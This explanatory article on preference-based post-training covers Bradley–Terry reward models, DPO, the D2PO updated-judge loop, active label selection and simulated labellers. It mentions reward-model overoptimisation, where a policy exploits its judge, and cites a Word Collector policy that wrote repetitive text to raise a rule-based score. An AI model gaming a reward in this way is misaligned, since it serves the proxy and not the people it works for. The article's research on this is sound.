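# Training a preference judge on human labels and the policy on the judge's labels

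## What do the judge and the policy each learn from?

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but often answers questions badly, so developers train it further, in a phase called post-training. Part of post-training uses comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two answers to the same prompt and training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became famous through ChatGPT. It is now one of several components of post-training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; last revised November 2026) describes it alongside supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable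 rewards, where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code. Comparisons matter most where no program can check the answer, such as when judging whether a reply is tactful.

Human labelling is slow and expensive. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour cost of one human-labelled example at about $1.30, and the cost of an example that one model writes and another labels at one to two cents. Developers often stretch a small set of human comparisons by training a second model, the judge, on them and having it compare the remaining examples. In the design discussed here, the judge learns only from human choices, while the model that developers want to improve learns mostly from the judge's choices.

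### One prompt, two answers

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A suggests a polite apology, a reason for the delay and a new deadline. Answer B suggests saying they were busy and letting the professor deal with it. A person reads both and picks A.

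That choice is a human label. In the training data, it is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. The triple leaves out the person's reasons and how close the choice was.

The policy is the model that writes the answers and that training is supposed to improve. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means any rule for choosing an action in a given situation. The judge is a model that takes a prompt with two answers and predicts which one a person would prefer. Its choice is a judge-made label. Most judges give each answer a single score, and these are called reward models. Others are ordinary language models prompted to compare the two answers. Banerjee and colleagues got their judge-made labels from an off-the-shelf model of this second kind, which they did not train on human labels for the task. Papers often call human labels "gold"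 and judge-made labels "silver", but authors also use "gold" for labels from a scoring rule or a large model that stands in for people in an experiment.

The source of the two answers also matters. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) defines on-policy data as data that comes from the model in training, and off-policy data as everything else. Because the policy keeps changing, an answer is strictly on-policy only if the current version of the policy produced it. In practice, though, most methods collect answers in batches between model updates, as *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes, so a pair can be slightly out of date by the time the policy trains on it.

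### From two scores to a probability

A reward model needs some rule that connects its scores to what people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose the polite answer scores 1.2 and the rude one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the formula gives a 69% chance that a person picks the polite answer. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69% because the formula uses only the gap, so a single score has no meaning on its own. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points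 predicts who will win.

Zeng and colleagues explain the formula by supposing that a person perceives each answer's true value plus some random error, and picks the answer with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the chance of picking A is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. The model therefore allows for people who sometimes pick the worse answer, as long as they do so less often as the gap in true value widens. But labellers also misclick and lose concentration, even on easy pairs, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under that assumption, the 69% in the example drops to about 67%, and the prediction never exceeds 95%, however large the gap.

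Training the judge means adjusting its weights so that these probabilities match the human labels. For each triple the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37, if the person picked the polite answer, and $-\log 0.31$, or about 1.17, if they picked the rude one. In the second case, the update moves the two scores towards the opposite order. The network is usually a copy of a language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a number instead of a next token.

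### How a label changes the policy

The policy can learn from the judge through reinforcement learning. The policy writes an answer, the judge scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the policy close to where it started, because the judge's scores are reliable only for answers somewhat like those it trained on.

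Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the scoring and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains the policy directly on triples with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right),$$

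averaged over all the triples. Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy, with its current weights $\theta$, produces the whole answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. Each log-ratio therefore measures how much more likely an answer has become since the start, and the bracket measures how much further the winner has risen than the loser. At the first step policy and reference are identical, the bracket is zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. It falls as the winner gains on the loser.

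The number $\beta$ sets how far the policy has to move to match a label. Matching the 69% from before requires the quantity inside $\sigma$ to reach 0.8. With $\beta = 0.5$, the bracket must reach 1.6, so the odds of the winning answer against the losing one have to rise about fivefold. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket must reach 8, and the odds have to rise nearly 3,000-fold, though this is only a small change per token over an answer of 200 tokens. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference.

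The loss looks like the judge's loss because it is the judge's loss in different clothes. The penalized reinforcement-learning problem has a known best solution, in which the policy's probability for an answer is the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by a constant for that prompt. Turn this round and the score becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

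Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the last term cancels, leaving the DPO loss. Every policy trained this way therefore implicitly assigns a score to any answer and can act as a judge.

Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a larger weight when the policy's implicit scores rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues report that the policy can degenerate without this weighting. The loss has no term for who supplied the label or how sure they were, which makes it easy, but also risky, to replace human labels with the judge's. For the pair with scores 1.2 and 0.4, DPO receives only "A won", as it would if a person had chosen A, although the judge's scores imply a 31% chance that a person would have chosen B.

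### Four designs

Once labels are interchangeable in this way, there are several ways to arrange who labels what.

| Design | Who labels for the judge? | Who labels for the policy? | Do judge and policy share weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on human labels | No separate judge | People | No separate judge |
| Fixed judge | People, once, before the policy trains | The judge | No |
| Updated judge | People, again and again while the policy trains | The judge, with a small share from people | No |
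| Self-judging | The policy itself, together with any human labels it trains on | The policy itself | Yes |

In ordinary DPO, people label pairs in advance, usually from the reference model or a public dataset, and nobody labels what the policy writes later. A fixed judge can label new on-policy pairs throughout training. But it gets no new information about human preferences after its last human label, and it tends to become less accurate as the policy's answers change. The obvious remedy is to have people label a few new pairs during training and retrain the judge on them.

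In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) prompt the policy to grade its own answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version without a grading prompt, in which an answer's score is its log-probability under the current policy. In both versions, every update to the policy also changes the judge.

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) proposed the updated-judge design in *D2PO*, under the name discriminator-guided DPO ("discriminator" is their word for the judge). *D2PO* describes the judge as training only on human ("gold") labels, and the policy as training on a larger, noisier set of labels that the judge makes for the policy's own recent answers. In the algorithm, the policy also trains on the gold labels, but the judge never trains on its own labels. One of their tasks used 5,600 gold labels, including 1,600 from before the main training began,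 and 64,000 judge-made labels.

### Where the separate judge came from

Christiano and colleagues used this arrangement in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate network learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on that network's scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did, and the judge was updated during training as new comparisons arrived. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable weights), using 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They collected the comparisons in large batches and retrained on everything gathered so far. Labellers preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written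 ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times the size that had only imitated examples. DPO removed the judge in 2023. In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues used the policy itself as the judge, partly because a separate frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy trains. Later that year, Singhal and colleagues addressed the same problem by updating a separate judge during training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still describes a learned judge as human judgment transferred into a reusable evaluator, and adds that its scores remain proxies for the real objective.

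### Experiments without people

The "human" labels in *D2PO* came from scoring rules, GPT-4 and a strong public reward model called Eurus, with no human labelling. Such substitutes are normal in the field, and most of the evidence on separate judges also relies on them.

The most obvious reason is cost. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid $3,000 for human labels on one set of 10,000 prompts, and another $242 each time they had people evaluate a model. Updating the judge raises the cost, because the policy writes different answers in every run and labels from one run do not carry over cleanly to the next. At $1.30 a label, the 4,000 new labels in the *D2PO* task above would cost $5,200 per run. Repeating the run to check for luck, or trying a second method, would add to that.

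The other reason to use a simulated labeller is that the experimenter can check the judge's scores against the labeller's. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs, on which they trained smaller judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They could then look up the "true" score of any answer whenever they wanted and see where the judge's score diverged from it. With real people, every such check would need a new round of labelling. The judges are deliberately smaller than the labeller. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a judge to capture fully, and that training a small judge on a large model's labels reproduces that shortfall. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025)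 still follows this approach, treating an existing preference model, PairRM, as the ground truth because human labels cost too much.

A setup like this can show whether a judge keeps agreeing with a fixed standard and whether the policy exploits the places where it doesn't, but not whether people would like the result. One *D2PO* task, Word Collector, gives a short answer one point for each of 30 common words it contains. Asked to record a sales conversation, a policy with 125 million parameters produced repetitive text including "to ensure the best possible experience to generate the best possible data". That answer scored 18, and a near-identical one scored 13. A person would reject both. Preferring the first is correct under the rule, and the experiment fairly tests how fast a method improves its score, but the rule has very little to do with helpfulness.

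Simulated labellers are also too consistent. Gao and colleagues' simulated labeller always picks the answer with the higher score, whereas people disagree with one another. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers with some care, found that researchers on the project agreed with each other only 73% of the time. In a small check by Banerjee and colleagues, with 50 comparisons per task, two annotators agreed on 80% of helpfulness pairs and 60% of summary pairs.

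Dubois and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a 7-billion-parameter model with several methods, once on simulated labels and once on crowdworkers' labels. The simulated labels came from 13 differently prompted models, and the researchers flipped a quarter of the choices at random to imitate human noise. The methods ranked in nearly the same order in simulation as with people, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). Excluding some ready-made models that they evaluated but didn't train, the correlation was 0.94.

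Then they tried a single GPT-4 prompt as the labeller. It did very well on the usual measure, agreeing with people about as often as people agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but training on its labels went differently from training on human ones. With human labels, and with the noisy simulated ones, optimising the policy harder against the judge improved its answers for a while and then made them worse, which is called overoptimisation. With the GPT-4 labels, this decline never appeared. GPT-4's choices varied far less than people's (0.1 against 0.35 on the paper's measure of variance), and the researchers suspect that human inconsistency is part of what makes a judge exploitable. A researcher using a simulated labeller this consistent could therefore conclude that it's safe to train for much longer than it is.

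The simulator that best reproduced the dynamics of human labels did so with noisy labels, but these were a poor substitute for human labels in training the policy. When people evaluated the policies, the one trained on the noisy labels beat a reference model only 43% of the time, no better than the model before this training, which won 44%. The policy trained on GPT-4 labels won 50% of the time, and the one trained on real human labels won 55%.

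Simulations are an even less reliable guide to how many human labels a method needs. Christiano and colleagues tested both human and simulated labels, and on the robotics tasks human labels were generally between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient. The exception was one task where human labels did better, apparently because the labellers' instructions mentioned standing upright, which was a useful hint. The human-label results came from single runs on robotics tasks, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

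More recent work also suggests caution in using language models as stand-ins for people. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026), simulated and real respondents agreed on the first choice in 53% of 78 design tasks, and the simulated ones were usually less decided, whereas the GPT-4 labeller was too decided. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated users exaggerated their edits, which made their preferences easier to infer than real people's. If the same holds for labels on pairs of answers, a judge will learn a simulated labeller's taste from fewer examples than a person's, and the label counts in papers such as *D2PO* are probably too low for human labellers.

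## How does the training loop run?

The *D2PO* loop spends most of its time on cheap labels. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, the judge picks one, and the policy trains on that choice. At fixed intervals the loop sends a few recent pairs to the gold labeller and retrains the judge on the results. In plain words, the algorithm from Singhal and colleagues looks like this:

```
 1  repeat until the budget runs out:
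 2      draw a prompt
 3      sample two answers to it from the policy
 4      add the pair to a pool
 5      score both answers with the judge; the higher score wins
 6      take a DPO step on the policy with that label
 7      at the end of each round:
 8          pick a few pairs from the pool
 9          for each of them:
10              get a gold label
11              train the judge on the gold label
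12              take a DPO step on the policy with the gold label
13          empty the pool
```

Line 3 uses the current policy, so the judge always labels fresh answers. Line 13 discards the old pairs, so the next gold labels also go to recent answers. Line 11 uses the Bradley–Terry loss, and the judge never trains on its own labels.

The listing handles one pair at a time, but actual training uses batches. The step counts in *D2PO* imply about 32 pairs per policy step. The judge has far fewer labels to learn from and trains more intensively on each. Its learning rate is twice the policy's, and it makes four passes over each batch of gold labels in the example settings of the code that Singhal, Lambert and colleagues released. The code also runs the judge as a separate server, which receives answers from the policy's training script and returns scores. The rest of the loop doesn't depend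 on what kind of model the server runs.

### A round on UltraFeedback

The most realistic task in *D2PO* uses prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of chat requests. The policy is a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already fine-tuned to follow instructions. GPT-4 labels the answers in place of people. It scores each answer from 1 to 5, and the answer with the higher score counts as the preferred one. Before the loop starts, the judge and the policy both train on the same 1,600 labelled pairs.

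In the first round, the policy writes two answers to each of 1,280 prompts. The judge labels all 1,280 pairs and stays fixed while the policy trains on them for about 40 steps. The loop then picks 100 of the pairs for GPT-4 to label. The judge trains on those 100 labels, the policy takes some more steps on them, and the loop discards the other 1,180 pairs.

Five such rounds use all 500 gold labels in the budget, which cost $60 in GPT-4 fees, or 12 cents each. By then the judge has produced 6,400 labels, or 12.8 per gold label. Training at this scale took about 18 hours on at most three GPUs.

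The judge improves in jumps between rounds. It has trained on 1,600 gold labels when it labels the first round, 1,700 when it labels the second, and 2,000 when it labels the fifth. The last 100 gold labels arrive after the judge has finished labeling, so in this run they can help only the policy. With shorter rounds, fewer gold labels would arrive too late to improve the judge's labeling. Singhal and colleagues also tried rounds of 160 judge-made and 10 gold labels on this task and saw similar results, so round length doesn't seem to matter much at this budget.

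### One pair, from score to update

One UltraFeedback prompt is a request to compare payment plans for online stores. The first answer covers paying upfront, instalments, subscriptions and discounts for paying in full. The second covers plans with interest, without interest and with deferred payment. GPT-4 scored the first answer 5 and the second 4. Those scores are real, but the other numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

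Suppose the judge scores the first answer 0.3 and the second 0.5. The gap of 0.2 implies a 55% chance that the labeller prefers the second answer, so the judge labels it the winner. That label is wrong, but nothing in the loop can detect the error yet.

The policy now takes a DPO step towards the second answer. Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of such a step is proportional to

$$\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w),$$

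where $\hat r_l$ and $\hat r_w$ are the policy's implicit scores for the loser and the winner. As in the previous section, an implicit score is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model. *D2PO* sets $\beta$ to 0.05. Say the log-probability of the first answer has risen by 4 since the start of training and that of the second by 2. The implicit scores are then 0.20 and 0.10, so the policy itself slightly favours the first answer. The label contradicts it, and $\sigma(0.20-0.10)$ comes to 0.525. Had the label agreed with the policy, the factor would have been 0.475.

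Because $\beta$ is so small, the factor stays close to one half for a long time. It falls to 0.1 only once the winner's log-probability has risen by 44 relative to the loser's. The policy therefore keeps taking nearly full-sized steps on pairs that it already ranks correctly.

At the end of the round, the small gap makes this pair a candidate for gold labelling. GPT-4 prefers the first answer. The judge had given this a 45% chance, so its loss is $-\log 0.45$, about 0.80, and the update moves its two scores towards the opposite order. The policy also takes a second step on the pair, towards the first answer and with a factor of about 0.475, which roughly cancels the earlier step.

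The policy trains on every gold-labelled pair twice, and the second label sometimes reverses the first. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, this happens for about 45% of pairs with a gap of 0.2. For the policy, many gold labels therefore only correct the judge's mistakes. Gold labels help more by training the judge, which applies what it learns to the next 1,280 pairs.

### The label budgets

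The other tasks in *D2PO* use the same loop with different labellers and much smaller models. Word Collector, from the previous section, counts common words. Unique Nouns counts the different nouns in a 50-token answer. Contrastive Distillation scores a text by how much more likely it is under a larger language model than under a smaller one. In Math Expressions, the policy solves an arithmetic expression step by step and loses points for every edit needed to correct its solution. A second version of UltraFeedback replaces GPT-4 with the Eurus reward model.

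| Task | Policy size (parameters) | Judge-made and gold labels per round | Rounds | Judge-made and gold labels in total | Judge-made labels per gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | 125 million | 64 and 4 | 250 | 16,000 and 1,000 | 16 |
| Word Collector | 125 million | 32 and 2 | 2,000 | 64,000 and 4,000 | 16 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 125 million | 160 and 5 | 400 | 64,000 and 2,000 | 32 |
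| Math Expressions | 1.3 billion | 160 and 10 | 200 | 32,000 and 2,000 | 16 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-4 | 7 billion | 1,280 and 100 | 5 | 6,400 and 500 | 12.8 |
| UltraFeedback, Eurus | 7 billion | 160 and 10 | 300 | 48,000 and 3,000 | 16 |

The last column makes the design look somewhat more label-efficient than it is, because it leaves out the 1,600 labels from before the loop. With those included, Word Collector has about 11 judge-made labels per gold label. The GPT-4 run on UltraFeedback has only 3, since its starting set is more than three times the size of everything GPT-4 labels afterwards. The starting pairs also have to be labeled, though the judge probably learns less about the current policy's answers from them than from later labels, because they don't come from that policy.

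The tasks also differ in how often the judge is updated. On Word Collector, it gets two new labels after every 32 pairs, so it changes almost as often as the policy. In the GPT-4 run, it stays frozen for 1,280 pairs at a time, so it behaves like a fixed judge that is replaced a few times.

### Which pairs get a gold label

Line 8 can pick the pairs with the smallest gap between the judge's two scores, which is the default, or pick pairs at random. A gap of zero means the judge gives each side a 50% chance of being preferred, so the default picks the pairs the judge is least certain about. Singhal and colleagues found that the two rules generally performed about the same. They used the smallest-gap rule on most tasks and random picks on Contrastive Distillation, where random worked better.

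One likely reason that asking about the hardest cases helps so little is that a small score gap can have two causes, and the gap alone can't distinguish them. The judge may not have learned enough to tell the answers apart, in which case a gold label is useful. Or the answers may be equally good, and there is little to learn from a label. *D2PO* gives an example of such a tie, two answers about a local planning department that both got 4.5 from GPT-4. The rule would probably do even worse with human labellers, because people's choices on near-ties are close to random, whereas a fixed scoring rule always gives the same answer.

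Several judges can separate the two cases. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) attaches 100 small scoring networks to one large shared network and measures how much their predictions differ. If all 100 give each answer in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, the pair is probably a tie. If half give one answer a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement shows that the available labels don't yet determine which answer is better. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers, and the pair the networks disagree on most goes to the labeller.

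One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The judges disagree least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most about "positive" and "Neutral." A rule that selects pairs only for their small gaps could easily use a gold label on the first pair.

In experiments at Google DeepMind, the policy had 9 billion parameters, and the labeller was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Unlike most simulated labellers, it picked the winner of each pair at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability, so it was sometimes inconsistent, as people are. With the same number of labels, choosing pairs by disagreement produced clearly better policies than choosing them at random.

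*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) also uses disagreement, but to choose prompts (this is Shrey Singhal, not the Prasann Singhal of *D2PO*). The policy writes 20 answers to a prompt, and each judge in a group votes for the best one. If the votes are scattered, a pair of answers to that prompt goes to the gold labeller. If the judges agree, they label a pair themselves, choosing the pair on which their average prediction is most confident. The loop also drops pairs that the judges consistently rate as near toss-ups, with a predicted chance of either answer being preferred between roughly 29% and 71%. With a single judge, this would drop every pair with a score gap below about 0.9, including the pairs that the *D2PO* rule is meant to select.

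Dropping those pairs made only a modest difference, but choosing which prompts to send to the labeller mattered more. With a 1-billion-parameter policy and a reward model as the labeller, the method beat sending the same share of prompts at random, at every label budget and in all three pairs of runs. However, its gold labels cover a much larger share of the data than those in *D2PO*. Over 500 steps, the run used 27,300 gold labels, while a method that sent every pair to the labeller used 64,000.

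Choosing pairs by disagreement alone may not be best either. In *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared rules for choosing pairs, using a reward model as the labeller and policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters across the paper. Picking the most uncertain pair worked less well than taking an answer that one of the judges rated highly and pairing it with the answer that made the comparison most uncertain. Presumably, training a judge to rank two bad answers is of little use if the policy will soon stop writing such answers.

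In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) reverse the *D2PO* rule and pick pairs with the largest gap. They have no separate judge, so they measure the gap with the policy's implicit scores. They argue that when the policy is confident and wrong, the DPO factor above is close to 1, so the label produces a large correction. Their full method also favours prompts where the policy is uncertain what to write. In experiments with GPT-4 as the labeller and policies of about a billion parameters, the full method raised win rates by 1 to 6 percentage points on average.

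If a confident policy is right, however, the factor is close to 0 and the label is almost wasted. Suppose the policy gives its preferred answer a chance $p$ of winning, and this chance is accurate. The factor is $1-p$ with probability $p$ and $p$ with probability $1-p$, so it averages $2p(1-p)$. That is 0.5 for a pair with no gap but only 0.09 for a gap of 3. On this measure, choosing pairs with large gaps helps only when the policy is badly overconfident. Muldrew and colleagues expect the policy to be wrong often early in training, which is when they see the benefit.

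*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this largest-gap method against random selection with newer policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using reward models and GPT-5 models as labellers. The method gave no consistent gain in win rate, and each cycle of selecting, labelling and training took about 20 times as long. It did help in one case, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained for harmlessness, where random selection sometimes led to a collapse in general ability. The method prevented this collapse under two of the labellers. Because the labels trained the policy directly, the result doesn't rule out a benefit from choosing labels for a judge.

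For *D2PO*, which has only one judge, random selection looks like a reasonable default because it takes no extra work and keeps near-ties from taking up a large share of the gold labels. Selecting by disagreement between several judges has better evidence, though all of it comes from simulated labellers.

### Gold labels that reach the policy directly

The judge learns from people, and the policy learns mostly from the judge. Line 12 also trains the policy on every gold label, and before the loop begins it has already trained on the 1,600 starting pairs.

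On Word Collector, 5,600 of the 69,600 labels that the policy learns from are gold, or 8%. In the GPT-4 run on UltraFeedback, 2,100 of 8,500 are gold, about a quarter. If that policy improves, some of the improvement may come from ordinary DPO on gold labels. For this reason, *D2PO* compares methods using the same total number of gold labels, including the starting set. Singhal and colleagues also report that starting from the 1,600 pairs didn't affect how their method compared with the alternatives.

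Line 12 includes gold labels in the policy's training data because a gold label is the most reliable label available for its pair, and withholding it would waste the money paid for it. Liu and colleagues also train their policy on a mixture of gold and judge-made labels. Singhal, Huang and Fayek do the same, but they don't train their judges on judge-made labels because they expect the judges' errors would then build up.

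Asghari and colleagues come closer to the short description. Their policy never trains on the labeller's choice itself. Even for a pair that has just received a gold label, they first update the judge and then train the policy on the judge's new prediction. They also use the predicted probability, where DPO uses only the winner. In their update, an answer's log-probability moves in proportion to

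$$p-\tfrac{1}{2}+\epsilon,$$

where $p$ is the judge's probability that the answer beats the other one, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that they add to keep performance from collapsing later in training. Leaving out $\epsilon$, a 55% prediction gives a push of 0.05, and a 95% prediction gives 0.45. The payment-plan mistake, made at 55%, would have done little harm under this rule. In *D2PO*, it had the same effect as a label that the judge was sure of.

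### Turning the loop into other designs

A few changes to the listing produce the other designs from the previous section. Deleting lines 7 to 13 gives the fixed-judge design, and line 4 can go too because it then has no purpose. The policy still writes new answers and the judge still labels them, but the loop collects no new gold labels. To keep the comparison fair, Singhal and colleagues train the fixed judge on all the gold labels before the loop starts. On Word Collector, that is 5,600 labels, whereas the updated judge starts with 1,600 and gets the other 4,000 during the loop.

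Self-judging replaces the judge's score in line 5 with the policy's implicit score $\hat r$ and removes line 11. The policy and judge are then the same model, so lines 6 and 12 each train both. In line 6, the judge therefore learns from its own labels.

When the policy labels its own pairs, the winner is always the answer with the higher implicit score, so the factor in the DPO step can never exceed one half and each step widens the existing gap between the two scores. In the payment-plan example, the policy would have picked the first answer and been right. Had it been wrong, only a gold label could have moved the scores the other way. A separate judge's label can differ from the policy's choice, as it did in the example. *D2PO* also tests a halfway version, in which a second model supplies implicit scores but trains only on gold labels.

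The loop uses only gold labels if the gold labeller chooses the winner in line 5 and lines 4 and 7 to 13 are deleted. If line 3 also samples from the starting model instead of the current policy, the result is ordinary DPO. In the released code, switching between a fixed judge, gold labels only and the full loop mostly means changing one setting, which holds the location of a saved judge, the name of a scoring rule or the address of the judge's server.

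With gold labels only, the Word Collector policy trains on 4,000 labelled pairs after the starting set, instead of 64,000. Singhal and colleagues trained it on each batch four times to make up some of the difference.

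## Why train a judge at all instead of training the policy on the human labels?

A judge trained on 1,000 human labels can label 16,000 new pairs, but those labels contain no new information about what people prefer. Everything in them comes from the human labels, the judge's pretraining and the policy's outputs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that says processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. If the judge and the policy start from the same pretrained model, the judge has no advantage from pretraining. Training the policy directly on the human labels should then work at least as well as training it on the judge's labels, and it's simpler.

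In practice it often works worse. Singhal and colleagues gave three methods the same 50,000 labels, which came from the scoring rules of their four synthetic tasks. DPO trained the policy on those labels directly. The other two methods trained a fixed judge on them, and the policy then learned from the judge's view of its own new answers, through either DPO or PPO. Higher scores are better:

| Task | Policy size (parameters) | DPO on the 50,000 labels | DPO on a fixed judge's labels | PPO on a fixed judge's scores |
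|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Nouns | 125 million | 12 | 33.2 | 24.9 |
| Word Collector | 125 million | 6.9 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Contrastive Distillation | 125 million | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Math Expressions | 1.3 billion | −17.1 | −3.5 | −13.2 |

With the same loss function, training the policy on the judge's labels worked better on all four tasks than training it on the human labels the judge had learned from, though the gain on Word Collector was small. Using a judge doesn't guarantee better results, since PPO also used one and did worse than plain DPO on two tasks.

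Some comparisons are less fair to direct training. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 410-million-parameter policy to match a target built from a reward model's scores. The policy ranked 56.0% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. The paper notes that DPO had no access to a reward model, so the two methods didn't have the same information. A reward model that has seen other labels, or that comes from a stronger pretrained model, can pass that extra knowledge on to the policy. The puzzle arises only when both routes start from the same labels and the same model.

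### When the two routes give the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training a judge first produces the same policy as training directly on the human labels with DPO. DPO applies the judge's loss to the policy's implicit scores, so if the judge and the policy can express the same set of scores, both methods learn the same scores. The best policy under the judge's scores is then the one DPO finds. For the polite and rude replies from the first section, with $\beta = 0.5$, both methods raise the odds of the polite one about fivefold.

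The proof works for any number of labels, but it assumes perfect optimisation and a policy network that can represent the best policy. It also doesn't guarantee that training reaches the same solution on both routes. With few labels, many sets of scores fit equally well, because an answer that nobody has compared with anything could have almost any score. The two routes then share the same set of solutions, but training may pick a different one on each.

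Swamy and colleagues tested how far this holds by making the two routes as alike as possible. They trained open Pythia models, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts using about 93,000 human comparisons. The judge and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model and trained on the same comparisons, and both routes updated the policy with DPO. On the judge route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the judge ranked them, and the policy trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o graded the final summaries.

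Training the policy on the judge's labels beat training it directly on the human labels by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same with small fractions of the data. The judge could also improve a policy that DPO had already trained on the same labels, and a second pass of DPO over those labels didn't match that improvement. The labels came from humans, which is rare in this literature, although the grader was still a model. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind likewise found that training without a reward model was not competitive.

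### Labels on what the policy now writes

One explanation is that a judge can label the policy's current answers. DPO on a fixed dataset compares only the labelled answers, so its loss can fall while the policy gets worse. Suppose the winner and the loser each start with a probability of 10%. If the winner falls to 5% and the loser to 0.5%, the loss falls because the winner is now ten times as likely as the loser. But the total probability of unlabelled answers has risen from 80% to 94.5%. If the policy samples new answers, some of these will appear, and a judge can mark down the bad ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, also says that fresh comparisons expose ranking failures that fixed ones can hide.

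*D2PO* provides strong evidence that, on the Word Collector task, which answers the labels covered mattered far more than how many labels there were. DPO with no judge scored 16.2 using 5,600 gold labels, of which 4,000 were on the policy's recent answers, but only 6.9 using 50,000 labels on old answers.

An experiment by Swamy and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-4o label pairs of summaries written by the starting policy. DPO on those labels did about as well as DPO on a judge's labels for new summaries by the same policy. But the results improved further when the judge labelled summaries by the DPO-trained policy. They take this as evidence that the judge's advantage doesn't depend on a wide range of training data. It also looks like a coverage effect, since the judge helped only on the kinds of summaries that the original labels didn't cover.

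Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) found in experiments that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed dataset could account for the gap by itself. Swamy and colleagues had a judge label new summaries for nearly three times as many prompts, and this barely raised the win rate. Besides, a label on a fresh answer helps only if it's right, so the judge has to rank unfamiliar answers better than the policy already does, even though it learned from the same labels.

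Fresh answers may also matter less for larger models. *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to check code, compared DPO on a fixed dataset with an on-policy reinforcement learning method. The gap between them shrank from 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 at 14 billion. The methods differ in more than their data, but the trend is a reason not to expect a modern system to gain as much as *D2PO*'s 125-million-parameter policies did.

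### Does a separate judge generalise better?

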